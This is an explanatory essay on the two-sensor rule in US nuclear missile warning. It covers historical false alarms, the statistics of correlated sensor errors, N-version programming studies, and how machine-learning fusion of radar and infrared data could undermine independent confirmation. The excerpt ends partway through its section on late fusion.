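# Learned Sensor Fusion and the Two-Sensor Rule in Nuclear Missile Warning

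## The two-sensor rule for confirming a missile attack

The United States watches for a nuclear missile attack with two kinds of sensor. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust plume, and ground radars detect radio echoes from the missile itself. Military writers use the word *phenomenology* for the physical effect that a sensor detects. Under the two-sensor rule, also called *dual phenomenology*, two sensor types that detect different physical effects must agree before anyone treats an attack as confirmed.

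The rule guards against false alarms, which are reports of attacks that are not happening. Sunlight on a cloud can resemble a rocket plume in a satellite's data, but it returns no radar echo on a ballistic path. A dead rocket stage falling out of orbit can resemble a warhead on radar, but it has no plume. The rule also makes missed attacks more likely, because either sensor's failure to detect a real attack can hold up the warning.

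According to the National Security Archive, the United States first got missile warning from the radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), which gave about fifteen minutes' notice. Satellites added a second type of sensor in the early 1970s. After investigating a run of false alerts, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) called the two-sensor rule, known as dual phenomenology, a "fundamental and critical design feature" in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Engineers can now train a single machine-learning model on data from both types of sensor. Whether the two sensors would still provide independent confirmation depends a good deal on how warnings pass from sensor to president, and on where that process has failed before.

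### From launch to the president

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) fired from Russia takes about 30 minutes to arrive. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) starts closer and takes less time. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) gives a range of eight to 35 minutes.

The first sensors are satellites. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes how the early American ones, the Defense Support Program series, detected missiles. The satellite spins once every ten seconds and sweeps a line of roughly 6,000 infrared pixels across the face of the earth, each pixel recording the light from a square about a kilometre wide. Its designers chose wavelengths that water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb. Sunlight reflected from low clouds has to cross the absorbing air twice, so most of it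 never reaches the telescope. The same absorption hides the missile until it has climbed to between 10 and 15 km, about a minute into the flight of an ICBM. On-board electronics filter out the slowly varying background and send every remaining signal above a preset level to the ground. A final check compares each sweep with the ones ten seconds before and after, since a real missile has usually moved into another square by then and most natural false signals have hardly moved.

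Sankaran puts first detection "within seconds" of launch, which is hard to reconcile with the minute that Forden and colleagues derive from the physics of the older satellites. By either estimate, the satellites report a missile long before the radars do, but they can follow it only while its engines burn.

A radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the radar's horizon. The main American warning radars are in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and the United Kingdom. Global Zero (2020), which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, has published a timeline in which the BMEWS radars detect ICBMs in mid-flight 10 to 15 minutes after launch, and warning crews confirm that an attack is under way only after that detection. The wait is shorter for submarine-launched missiles, which coastal radars called Pave Paws should detect within minutes, according to Hart and Goldwater.

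Satellite and radar data both go to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command with its warning centre inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* described the routine in 1985. Sensors send launch data to the mountain automatically. While the NORAD command director checks with the sensor sites, the Pentagon's command centre opens a conference call with the other command posts. NORAD staff correlate the reports, working out whether a satellite detection and a radar track belong to the same missile, and weigh the result against current intelligence. The NORAD commander judges whether North America is under attack.

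In 1980 the conference calls had three levels. Staff held a missile display conference to evaluate a detection. If the NORAD commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would also have included the president, but nobody had convened one as of October 1980. Hart and Goldwater reported that in 1979 the command posts held 1,544 routine display conferences and another 78 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. From January 1979 through June 1980, only four events led to a threat assessment conference.

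The president has very little time to decide on a response. According to War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, planners allowed at least five minutes for the launch sequence of a counterstrike, which left about 25 for detection, assessment, notification and decision. Global Zero's timeline has the president choose a response about 17 minutes after launch. If data from radar, the second sensor type, arrives 10 to 15 minutes after launch, it comes only two to seven minutes before the choice is due. The physicist Richard Garwin, whom Sankaran quotes, complained that such a system leaves the decision-maker "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors and the communication systems". Nobody would have time to repeat the cross-check, so the president relies on the warning crews to have done it properly.

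### What the instruction requires

The most detailed public text on American warning procedure is Strategic Instruction 534-16, which US Strategic Command, the military command in charge of nuclear forces, issued in September 2011. The Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, obtained a redacted copy through a freedom-of-information request in 2018. In July 2026 its director published a close reading, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026), where NUDET means nuclear detonation. Hayes cautions that a newer instruction may have replaced 534-16, but he expects the basic design to have lasted.

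The instruction uses dual phenomenology to measure warning coverage, which reflects the system's capability "to provide dual phenomenology detection of ICBM and SLBM launches". Strategic Command calculates this coverage from the separate capabilities of the infrared and radar systems. Each is rated by the share of a defined threat area that it covers: red below 25 percent, yellow from 25 to 74.9 percent, and green from 75 percent. Here the two-sensor rule describes what the equipment can do, and the definition includes no requirement that officers disregard a missile that only one sensor type has detected.

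The instruction then divides warning into three roles. Detection distinguishes an event, such as a launch, from known satellites and from background noise like the aurora or solar glare. Discrimination separates events that threaten American interests from those that do not. Notification sends the results to the command centres. Each role carries a trade-off between doing the job well and producing what the instruction calls anomalous reports. Strategic Command can adjust the trade-off, but the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated". If noise or a satellite resembles a real event at the detection stage, "the sensor system and or operator" could generate and release a notification, so one site with one kind of sensor can put a report into the chain.

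Warning of shorter-range missiles aimed at forces in a region, called theater warning, follows a different strategy. Because flight times are so short, theater commanders adopted "assured" warning, which puts the fastest possible report ahead of an unambiguous one and accepts more false reports. In peacetime, operators must take two separate actions to release a theater report, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis, a site commander may reduce this to one. The theater system also uses stereo coverage, in which two infrared satellites view the same area from different angles. This helps to locate a missile in three dimensions, but it does not satisfy the two-sensor rule because both satellites detect the same physical effect, and another source that is hot enough could cause a false detection by both.

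The strategic and theater systems are nominally separate but share satellites and ground stations. Hayes points out that a misconfigured or failed ground station could therefore disturb both.

### What the rule governs

Published accounts disagree about when the second sensor becomes necessary. According to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), the United States issues an alert only when at least two different and independent sensor systems have detected the threat. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* instead treats the second sensor as a condition for launching a retaliatory strike. In War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue*, Frank Nuño, a naval officer, and Vaughn Standley, who managed research on detecting nuclear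 detonations, describe pairing infrared sensors with detonation sensors. The detonation sensors clarify a warning by showing whether the missile's flight ended in a nuclear explosion, so this confirmation comes only after the warhead arrives.

The primer's version is the hardest to reconcile with the record. The instruction lets a single site release a notification. In 1980 the satellites alone could set off a missile display conference, and the duty officer at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bomber force, had orders to alert the crews on any indication of attack. Bomber crews started their engines that June, when neither sensor type had detected anything. Most of the evidence suggests that one sensor type is enough for a report and for reversible precautions, and that a second is needed to confirm an attack. It is harder to tell from open sources how far this rule binds a president,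 since much of the system remains classified.

Requiring several sensors to agree before ground software issues a report also lowers the chance of getting a report at all. Nuño and Standley know this problem from detonation detection, where insiders call it "the silent sensor syndrome". How much that chance falls, and how many false alarms are avoided, depend on how independent the sensors are and can be worked out with simple arithmetic.

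### Where the false alarms came from

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's computers showed a mass missile raid on the United States because simulated attack data had got into the live system. The data had not come from the satellites or the radars. Press reports at the time blamed an employee who had loaded the wrong training tape, but the National Security Archive calls this a distortion and identifies the source as software that simulated a Soviet attack. NORAD never fully established how the data got into the live system. Its commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether human error, computer error or both had caused it. Hart and Goldwater, who focus on the following year's alarms, do not record what the sensors' own displays showed that night.

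The record of the 1980 false alarms is much fuller. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command indicated two submarine missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it indicated more. Officers there telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The Strategic Air Command controller still sent crews to their aircraft to start engines. The display cleared, then showed ICBMs, and later the Pentagon's display began to show submarine missiles as well. The Pentagon duty officer eventually called a threat assessment conference, mostly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Even so, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after the NORAD commander had confirmed there was no threat. The false indications returned on 6 June, while NORAD was running the same equipment configuration to try to find the fault.

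The fault was in an integrated circuit in a communications multiplexer, the device that put NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts. To keep the lines open, NORAD sent these posts a constant stream of filler messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The faulty chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD had no display of the messages it was sending. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, later testified that the chip cost 46 cents and that the repair, with the associated test procedures and facilities, cost over $16 million.

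According to Hart and Goldwater, the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not follow a pattern that a real attack would produce, and different posts were receiving different numbers. Officers could check the sensor data themselves because the satellites and Pave Paws radars sent them directly to the three other major command posts as well as to NORAD. But the BMEWS radars, which would detect ICBMs, sent their data only to NORAD, so the other posts received only NORAD's analysis.

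Both alarms began downstream of the sensors, in computers that handled data from both satellites and radars. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes two supposedly separate channels fail together. Infrared light and radar echoes are physically distinct, but that doesn't help an officer who sees both only through the faulty computer. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) called the communications segment the "single most critical element" of the computer system because all communications ran through it. Random 2s look like nonsense, while a simulation designed to resemble a Soviet raid would presumably give an officer who judged by the pattern alone less reason for doubt.

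One change after June 1980 amounted to a two-source rule for the computers. Under most conditions, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had to compare data received directly from the sensors with data received through NORAD before alerting the crews.

Other alarms did begin in a sensor. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo that watched for submarine-launched missiles picked up a rocket body about to fall out of orbit and generated a false report of a launch and an impact point. In the best-known case, the Soviet satellite warning system reported an American missile salvo in 1983, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm. He later said the satellites had given the warning "with the highest degree of certainty". Sankaran's account of that night mentions no radar evidence in either direction, and Petrov said he relied on a gut feeling and the thought that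 nobody starts a war with only five missiles. A second type of sensor can guard against a fault in the first, but radar cannot help until the supposed missiles would have risen above its horizon, and Petrov had to decide before then. The Russian alarm of January 1995 involved a real rocket, a scientific one launched from Norway, which the Russian warning system took for a possible attack.

### Where a trained model would come in

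The older satellites used a rule written by engineers to decide what to report. They filtered the signal, compared it with a fixed threshold, and sent whatever exceeded it. A lower threshold catches fainter missiles but lets through more noise. This is the adjustable trade-off in the Strategic Command instruction.

A trained model, by contrast, learns its rule from examples, called training data. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training runs the function on the examples and adjusts the parameters until the outputs are close to the right answers. A classifier is a trained model that sorts its input into categories, here "launch" and "no launch". It usually also gives a confidence score, which rises as the input looks more like one category than the other. Operators still have to choose a threshold, the score above which the system raises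 a report. A score of 0.99 does not necessarily mean that the model will be right 99 times in 100. That depends on how the model was trained and how closely the new case resembles the training data. This matters more than usual for missile warning because nobody has a recording of a nuclear missile attack on the United States, so the examples of attack have to come from test launches, missile firings elsewhere and simulation.

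Saltini and colleagues expect AI-driven fusion of sensor data to cut false alarms and speed up confirmation, and a model that weighs infrared and radar data together may well do both. But if the model produces a single verdict with a single score, it makes only one judgement where the two-sensor rule requires two, even though the sensors still rely on different physics. The model learns to read both streams through one training procedure and one set of examples, and a flaw in either could make it misread a harmless event in both streams for the same reason. It might also come to depend almost entirely on one stream, in which case the other sensor would add little. In June 1980 the officer could check NORAD's message against the satellites' own data, but an officer given only the fused score would have nothing to compare it with.

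## What it means for two warnings to be independent

The two-sensor rule depends on the satellites and radars being independent of each other. Engineers and officers use "independent" for at least four different properties, and a warning system can have some without the others.

Two sensors have different physics if they respond to different effects, such as heat and radio echoes. They have separate equipment and software if they share no part, such as a data line or a program, whose failure could disturb both. They get separate human judgement if different people assess each sensor's data before hearing the others' conclusions. These three properties describe how people build and staff the system, while conditional independence describes its errors. Two sensors are conditionally independent if, once you know whether there is an attack, learning what one reports does not help you predict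 what the other will report.

The words "given the truth" matter because good sensors agree most of the time. Both should report a real attack and neither should report anything on a quiet night, so anyone who knows what the satellites report can make a good guess about the radars. The useful question is narrower. On a night with no attack, does a false report from the satellites make a false report from the radars more likely? If it does not, then

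P(both report | no attack) = P(satellites report | no attack) × P(radars report | no attack),

where the bar means "given". The same question arises for real attacks, where the errors are misses, and the answer may differ. Two sensors could have unrelated false alarms and still fail to detect the same missiles.

Conditional independence is the only kind of independence used to calculate the false-alarm rate. An inspector can confirm that two sensors use different physics, run on separate computers and have separate crews, but these checks don't establish that the sensors' errors are unrelated. People infer this from the other properties, and they are often wrong.

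### Three hard cases

In stereo coverage, two infrared satellites view the same plume, providing two sensors but only one phenomenology. Each satellite has its own telescope and electronics, so a fault on board one should not appear in the other. They also view the scene from different angles, so sunlight that glances off a cloud towards one may miss the other. But a hot object radiates towards both, and Hayes notes that early warning sensors can pick up the heat of aircraft afterburners. Both satellites also send their data to a Mission Control Station on the ground, which fuses the data into event reports.

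Warnings from a satellite and a radar can be dependent even if the two use different physics and entirely separate equipment. This can happen when operators use a satellite report to decide where to aim the radar, a practice known as cueing. Cueing helps the radar find real missiles sooner, because its operators can concentrate on a small patch of sky and accept fainter echoes there, but fainter echoes also include more noise. Suppose the satellites and the radar each raise a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000, but the lower threshold raises the radar's rate to one in 100 whenever the satellites have already reported something. The two will then raise false alarms together ten times as often as they would without the cue, although neither has a fault. If the radar looked only where the satellites pointed it, it would also miss every missile that they missed. Operators could avoid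 most of the extra false alarms by using the cue to aim the radar and keeping the usual threshold for confirmation. Similarly, a radar crew that has already heard about the satellite report may read an ambiguous track as confirmation.

Two sensors with different physics, hardware and crews can still produce a false warning together if they feed one computer, as the alarms of 1979 and 1980 showed. The instruction that Hayes analyses describes a communications processor that receives sensor reports and sends out the correlated results. To make delivery more likely, the system transmits each report over a fast line and over a slower one that should survive an attack, and the processor deletes the second copy. If the deletion failed, a command centre could receive one detection twice, and the two copies would still be only one piece of evidence.

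If the data lines or the shared computers at Cheyenne Mountain stop working, sensor sites pass their data to the warning centre by voice in a set format. This backup covers outages, but in June 1980 the computers were running and sending out wrong numbers, which is a harder fault to recognise.

Human checks can also lack independence. One operator performs both actions that release a theater warning report, so requiring two actions guards against accidental release but doesn't add a second opinion. When the Missile Warning Center polls the participants in a theater warning call, they acknowledge that they have heard the report but don't assess the data themselves.

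### What a small correlation costs

Suppose that each sensor type raises a false alarm on a harmless event with probability p. Let S equal 1 when the satellites do so and 0 when they do not, and let R record the same for the radars. Each has average p and variance p(1 − p). The probability of a joint false alarm is the average of S × R. This equals the product of the two averages plus the covariance, which measures how far S and R rise and fall together. The correlation r is the covariance divided by the variance, so it is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 if the two always err together. Hence

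P(both raise a false alarm) = p² + r·p(1 − p).

With p = 0.001, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation r | Joint false alarms per million harmless events | Chance that the second sensor raises a false alarm once the first has |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 11 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 101 | 10% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100% |

Here, a correlation of 0.01 between the two sensors' errors makes a false confirmation 11 times as likely as it would be if the errors were independent, though a correlation that small would be negligible in many fields. The effect is large because errors are so rare that even a weak correlation produces more joint errors than chance does.

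If a shared cause, such as a faulty computer, accounts for one in every 100 of each sensor's false alarms, and the other 99 arise independently in each sensor, the correlation r is almost exactly 0.01. If the shared cause accounts for one in ten, r is about 0.1.

Correlated errors limit how much better sensors reduce joint false alarms. When errors are independent, cutting each sensor's false alarm probability p tenfold cuts joint false alarms a hundredfold. If the correlation r stays at 0.01, cutting p from 0.001 to 0.0001 cuts them only about elevenfold.

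Correlation has the opposite effect on missed attacks. If each sensor type misses an attack with probability m, then a system that needs both to report misses it with probability 2m − P(both miss). If m is 5 percent and misses are independent, the two-sensor rule fails to confirm 9.75 percent of attacks, nearly twice the rate for either sensor alone. If both sensors missed exactly the same attacks, the rule would fail on only 5 percent. Correlated misses therefore slightly reduce the share of attacks the rule fails to confirm, but correlated false alarms take away the benefit that justifies the rule.

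### Why separately built channels fail together

Engineers can often trace a common-cause failure to a part that the channels share. Channels that share no parts can also fail together if the same situation is difficult for both. Software engineers studied this in the 1980s through N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of a program from one specification and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. Its proponents hoped that teams who never spoke to each other would make different mistakes.

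Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave a mathematical reason to doubt this. They treated the writing of a program as a random draw from all the programs that a population of programmers might write. For each input x, the difficulty θ(x) is the share of those programs that would fail on it. A randomly drawn program therefore fails with probability E[θ], where E means the average over the inputs that the system meets. Now draw two programs separately. On any particular input they fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

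P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is what independence would predict. The second is the variance of difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each come up tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin shows tails half the time, but both show tails 26 percent of the time instead of 25. This is because a tail on one coin makes it more likely that conditions favour tails on the other.

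Separately written programs can fail together far more often than independence would predict. In an example from *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), no program fails on 99 percent of inputs, and between 10 and 70 percent of the programs that teams might write fail on each of the rest. On average, a single program fails on 0.58 percent of inputs, and two separately written programs both fail on 0.37 percent, about 110 times the 0.0034 percent that independence would predict.

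The model also applies to false alarms if the inputs are harmless events and a failure is a mistaken report of an attack. Suppose one harmless event in 500 is of a confusing kind that fools each of two detectors half the time, and nothing else fools either. Each detector then has a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, as before. But both raise false alarms on one event in 2,000, which is 500 times the rate expected if their errors were independent, and the correlation between their errors is about 0.5.

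These detectors are independent on each particular event. Once you know that an event is of the confusing kind, knowing that one detector is wrong gives you no more information about whether the other is. But the two-sensor rule needs them to be independent given only that there is no attack, and they are not. Showing that two detectors don't influence each other is therefore not enough to show that they meet the rule's condition.

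Adding more versions helps less than it would if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee calculated that a majority vote among five programs would fail about 100 times less often than a single program, compared with more than 100,000 times less often under independence. They had no data on how difficulty varies, so they chose a distribution they thought reasonable. The size of the gap is therefore only illustrative, but its direction does not depend on the distribution they chose.

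### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested the assumption directly, using a task from missile defence. Each program read simulated radar echoes, checked them against 15 conditions, and decided whether to signal the launch of an interceptor. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions and students at the University of California, Irvine wrote 18. All worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Every version had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each so that a common test would not filter out shared faults. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

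Six of the programs never failed, and all but four were right on more than 99.9 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on two cases. The test statistic was 100.51, above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99 percent level.

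About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. That mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, but whenever the second program failed, the first failed too. Shared teaching does not explain the common faults, since they all involved programs from both universities. When the researchers asked them which parts were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

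The result annoyed supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and his former students. They objected that the programming process was casual, the problem small and the testing inadequate. In their own study of six programs in six languages, only one pair of identical faults appeared among the 82 removed before acceptance testing.

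In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argued that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA study had tested for such failures. Their own programs failed on an average of 0.07% of cases, against 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, although they conceded that the UCLA test cases may have been unusually hard. They also cited a later NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, which included one of their critics and reached the same conclusion.

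Knight and Leveson make the stronger case on independence, because they measured coincident failures and their critics offered no comparable measurement. It is less certain how far their result extends, since the programmers were students, the programs were only a few hundred lines long, and they limited their own conclusion to the problem they had studied. A more disciplined process might reduce coincident failures, but Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults in the 27 programs and thought that minor changes to the development environment would make little difference.

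Redundancy did help, lowering the average failure rate from 0.0007 for one program to 0.00004 for a majority vote of three. A designer who assumed independence would have expected about 0.000001, roughly a fortieth of the actual rate for the vote. Littlewood and colleagues add that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system.

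The question has returned now that language models can write many versions of a program cheaply, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes. If one model writes all the versions, there is even less reason to expect their mistakes to be unrelated.

### When two channels find different events hard

Eckhardt and Lee drew both programs from the same pool, so whatever was hard for one was hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the channels come from different pools, as they would if the teams had to use different methods. Each channel then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and

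P(both fail) = E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The variance is now a covariance, which can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one channel tend to be easy for the other, the two fail together less often than independent channels would. If every input is equally hard for one channel, the covariance is zero, however much difficulty varies for the other. *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2004) applies this special case to nuclear reactor protection.

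Littlewood and Miller's result is the best theoretical argument for dual phenomenology. Sunlit clouds and falling rocket stages each confuse one sensor type but not the other. Suppose one harmless event in 500 fools the satellites half the time but never the radars, and a different one in 500 does the reverse. Each sensor type then has a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, and the two never raise a false alarm on the same event. The correlation between their errors is about −0.001, the lowest possible at this error rate. The joint false-alarm rate can therefore fall to zero while the correlation barely changes.

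Not every harmless event affects only one sensor. In *A note on reliability estimation of functionally diverse systems*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (1999) examined a similar engineering problem, a protection system with one channel that reads temperature and another that reads pressure. Even if the channels fail independently at every particular combination of temperature and pressure, they may not fail independently overall. Temperature and pressure are related, so a temperature that is difficult for one channel may tend to occur with a pressure that is difficult for the other. They saw a strong possibility of positive covariance between the failures and thought a claim of negative covariance would be harder still to justify. They considered using different inputs good practice, but did not think it justified multiplying the two failure rates together.

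In missile warning, the obvious event that is hard for both sensor types is a rocket launch that is not an attack. Infrared sensors and radars could both have correctly detected the Norwegian rocket of 1995, for example. Suppose the previous example also included one harmless launch in every 10,000 events, and each sensor type mistook it for an attack half the time. Joint false alarms would rise from zero to 25 per million events, more than 20 times the rate expected if the two sensor types' false alarms were independent. Adding a sensor that relies on different physics cannot help much here, because the first sensor has correctly detected a rocket, but advance notice of the launch can. The instruction that Hayes analyses puts pre-planned American and Canadian launches in their own category. It also sorts domestic and cooperative launches by how likely the sensors are to detect them, with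 a separate class for research rockets.

Because satellites and radars rely on different physics, different natural events, such as sunlit clouds and falling debris, probably cause their false alarms. This helps only with errors that begin with what the sensors detect. Suppose a computer handling both data streams generates false satellite and radar reports of an attack on one harmless event in 100,000. That adds ten joint false alarms per million events. Two independent sensors that each err once in 1,000 events would produce only one, and improving either sensor would not reduce the ten caused by the computer.

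Engineers can keep the channels separate further downstream by using different computers, programs and crews, but separation has drawbacks. Airbus used diverse software in the flight controls of its A320 family. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between the software and system engineers, an important defence against errors in the requirements. Designers of a warning system face a similar choice about where software should first combine infrared and radar data, because any error introduced after that point affects both.

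## Early, intermediate and late fusion of radar and infrared data

Software can combine infrared and radar data at one of three stages. In early fusion, it joins the raw measurements and a single model processes the result. In intermediate fusion, a separate part of the model turns each sensor's measurements into features, which are lists of numbers that summarise the input, and the rest of the model processes the joined features. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector and the software combines the detectors' final outputs. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* describes a trade-off between early and late fusion. Early fusion keeps the most information about how the two sensors' data relate, but it needs precise calibration and timing. Late fusion tolerates moderate misalignment and works better when a sensor degrades, but it loses much of that information.

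Researchers use these names loosely. Joining two sensors' features end to end is intermediate fusion by the definitions above, but Sakellariou, Votis and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Sensor Fusion for UAV Classification Based on Feature Maps*, call it late fusion, and *Limited-Data Radar–Audio Fusion for Room-Level Intrusion Detection* calls it early fusion. Anyone assessing a warning system therefore needs to know where in the model the sensors' data are combined, because this may not be clear from the label.

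### One launch, two records

Suppose a simulation launches one ICBM at the United States. The timings are invented but fit the public estimates. The satellites detect the plume after one minute and take a reading every ten seconds until the engines stop at four minutes, which gives about 18 readings. The radar detects the missile at 12 minutes and measures it once a second, so by minute 13 it has about 60 readings. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *A Weighted Decision-Level Fusion Architecture for Ballistic Target Classification in Midcourse Phase*, simulated radars that observed a missile over a similar window, from 540 to 820 seconds after launch.

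In the simulated launch, the infrared record ends eight minutes before the radar record begins. Much research on fusion deals with sensors that observe the same thing at the same time. Sakellariou and colleagues, who classify drones with thermal and optical cameras and a radar, paired each camera detection with a radar detection no more than half a second away, a period in which they calculated that a drone moves at most about 7 metres. The same half-second window would produce no pairs in the simulated launch. Software would have to extrapolate the missile's path from the plume, because it could not interpolate between two measurements. At roughly 7 km a second the missile covers about 3,400 km in eight minutes, so an error of 1 percent in its estimated speed would put the predicted position off by more than 30 km.

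The two sensors also measure position differently. A single satellite gives the direction of a plume but not its distance, while a radar measures distance directly. The shape of the data can differ too. *Radar-Infrared Sensor Fusion Based on Hierarchical Features Mining* notes that a radar range profile is a one-dimensional list of echo strengths, while an infrared image has two dimensions.

A person or a program then has to match the records. The missile may have separated into a warhead, a spent stage and perhaps decoys by the time the radar detects it, so one plume can correspond to several radar tracks. *On BMD Target Tracking* (Serakos, 2014), a paper on ballistic missile defence, divides track fusion into two steps. The software first establishes that two tracks belong to the same object and then combines them. Submarine-launched missiles may be easier to match, since a coastal radar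 might detect them while their engines are still burning.

### Early fusion

Early fusion requires the data from both sensors to be in one format before the model runs. This can be simple when two cameras view the same scene. In *Early versus Late RGB-Infrared Fusion for Counter-UAV Detection*, De Zan, Tavaris and colleagues (2026) aligned a colour image with a thermal image and replaced the blue values with the thermal ones. Each pixel then held a red, a green and a thermal value, so an ordinary detector for colour images could process the result.

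For the simulated launch, software could lay a grid over the missile's predicted path and give each square two values, one for infrared brightness and one for radar echo strength. To fill the grid, it would have to move the plume's position forward by eight minutes. If a dead satellite passed near the predicted spot, the software could put the satellite's echo in the same square as the plume's heat, and the model would receive data that looked like a well-matched missile. This error would arise before the model ran, and it would affect the evidence from both sensors.

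According to *Robust Ground Target Detection by SAR and IR Sensor Fusion*, engineers often use pixel-level fusion for sensors that use the same physics, while feature-level or decision-level fusion is feasible for different types of sensor, such as imaging radar and infrared. The two-sensor rule is valuable because radar and infrared use different physics, but that difference also makes early fusion awkward. Wei and colleagues add that combining raw signals from sensors on different platforms takes a lot of communication bandwidth, and warning satellites and radars are thousands of kilometres apart.

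Suppose the early-fusion model gives the launch a score of 0.97. The model produces no separate infrared or radar verdict, so a person who wants to check one sensor has to go back to its raw readings, if the system has kept them. Parameters set in training determine whether strong infrared data could push the score over the threshold when the radar detects nothing, and all of those parameters process both sensors' data.

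### Intermediate fusion

Intermediate fusion gives each sensor its own encoder, the part of the model that turns measurements into features. The two encoders can take inputs of different shapes, so one can process 18 brightness readings while the other processes 60 radar readings. The simplest way to join the results is concatenation, which puts the two lists of features end to end. In the radar and audio alarm mentioned above, 512 radar features and 128 audio features become one list of 640, and a classifier calculates its score from that list.

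The simplest classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The total then has an infrared part, A, and a radar part, B, and the score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(A + B)),

which turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. If A and B are both 2, the score is 0.98. If A is 6 and B is −2, the radar features count against a missile, but the total is still 4 and the score is still 0.98. An officer who receives only the score cannot tell whether the sensors agreed or one outweighed the other. Engineers could display A and B separately in a model this simple. Most classifiers have further stages that mix the features, after which the total no longer splits into two parts.

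Cross-attention is a more elaborate way to join features, and it lets the model learn which parts of the two records belong together. For each radar measurement, the model calculates a list of numbers called a query. For each infrared reading, it calculates two lists, a key and a value. Multiplying the query by a key, number by number, and adding the products gives a matching score. The model divides this by the square root of the lists' length, d, and applies a function called softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It then uses the weights to average the infrared values. In matrix form, with Q, K and V for the queries, keys and values,

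output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

*A Light Perspective for 3D Object Detection* (2025) uses this method to combine a car's laser-ranging and camera data. It takes the queries from the laser data and adds the output back to the laser features.

Suppose the infrared record of the simulated launch contains the real plume and two sunlit clouds. If the scaled matching scores for one radar measurement are 3, 0 and 0, softmax gives the plume a weight of about 91 percent and each cloud about 4.5 percent. The model therefore adds mostly plume information to that radar measurement's features.

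Cross-attention suits records that are hard to align. *FastBEVFusion* (2026), which joins laser and camera data on maps that only partly line up, found that cross-attention could learn to match the right items, while simple addition and concatenation were unsuitable. But cross-attention does the matching inside the model, where it is harder to question than a match made by NORAD's staff. The attention weights also add up to 1 however poor the match. If the infrared record held only three clouds, each with a score of 0, the model would still add their average to the radar features, unless its designers had included an option to match nothing.

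A person can read the raw radar and infrared data that go into an intermediate fusion model, but the features it computes from each sensor's data are not verdicts, and people usually can't interpret them. As with early fusion, no written rule determines whether one sensor can trigger or veto a warning alone.

### Late fusion

With late fusion, the infrared detector might give the simulated launch a score of 0.95 at minute two, while the missile is still below the radar's horizon, and the radar detector might give it 0.90 at minute 13. A fixed rule then combines the two scores. An AND rule confirms the launch only if both scores pass a threshold, as the two-sensor rule requires. An OR rule confirms it if either score passes, so it does not reproduce the two-sensor rule.

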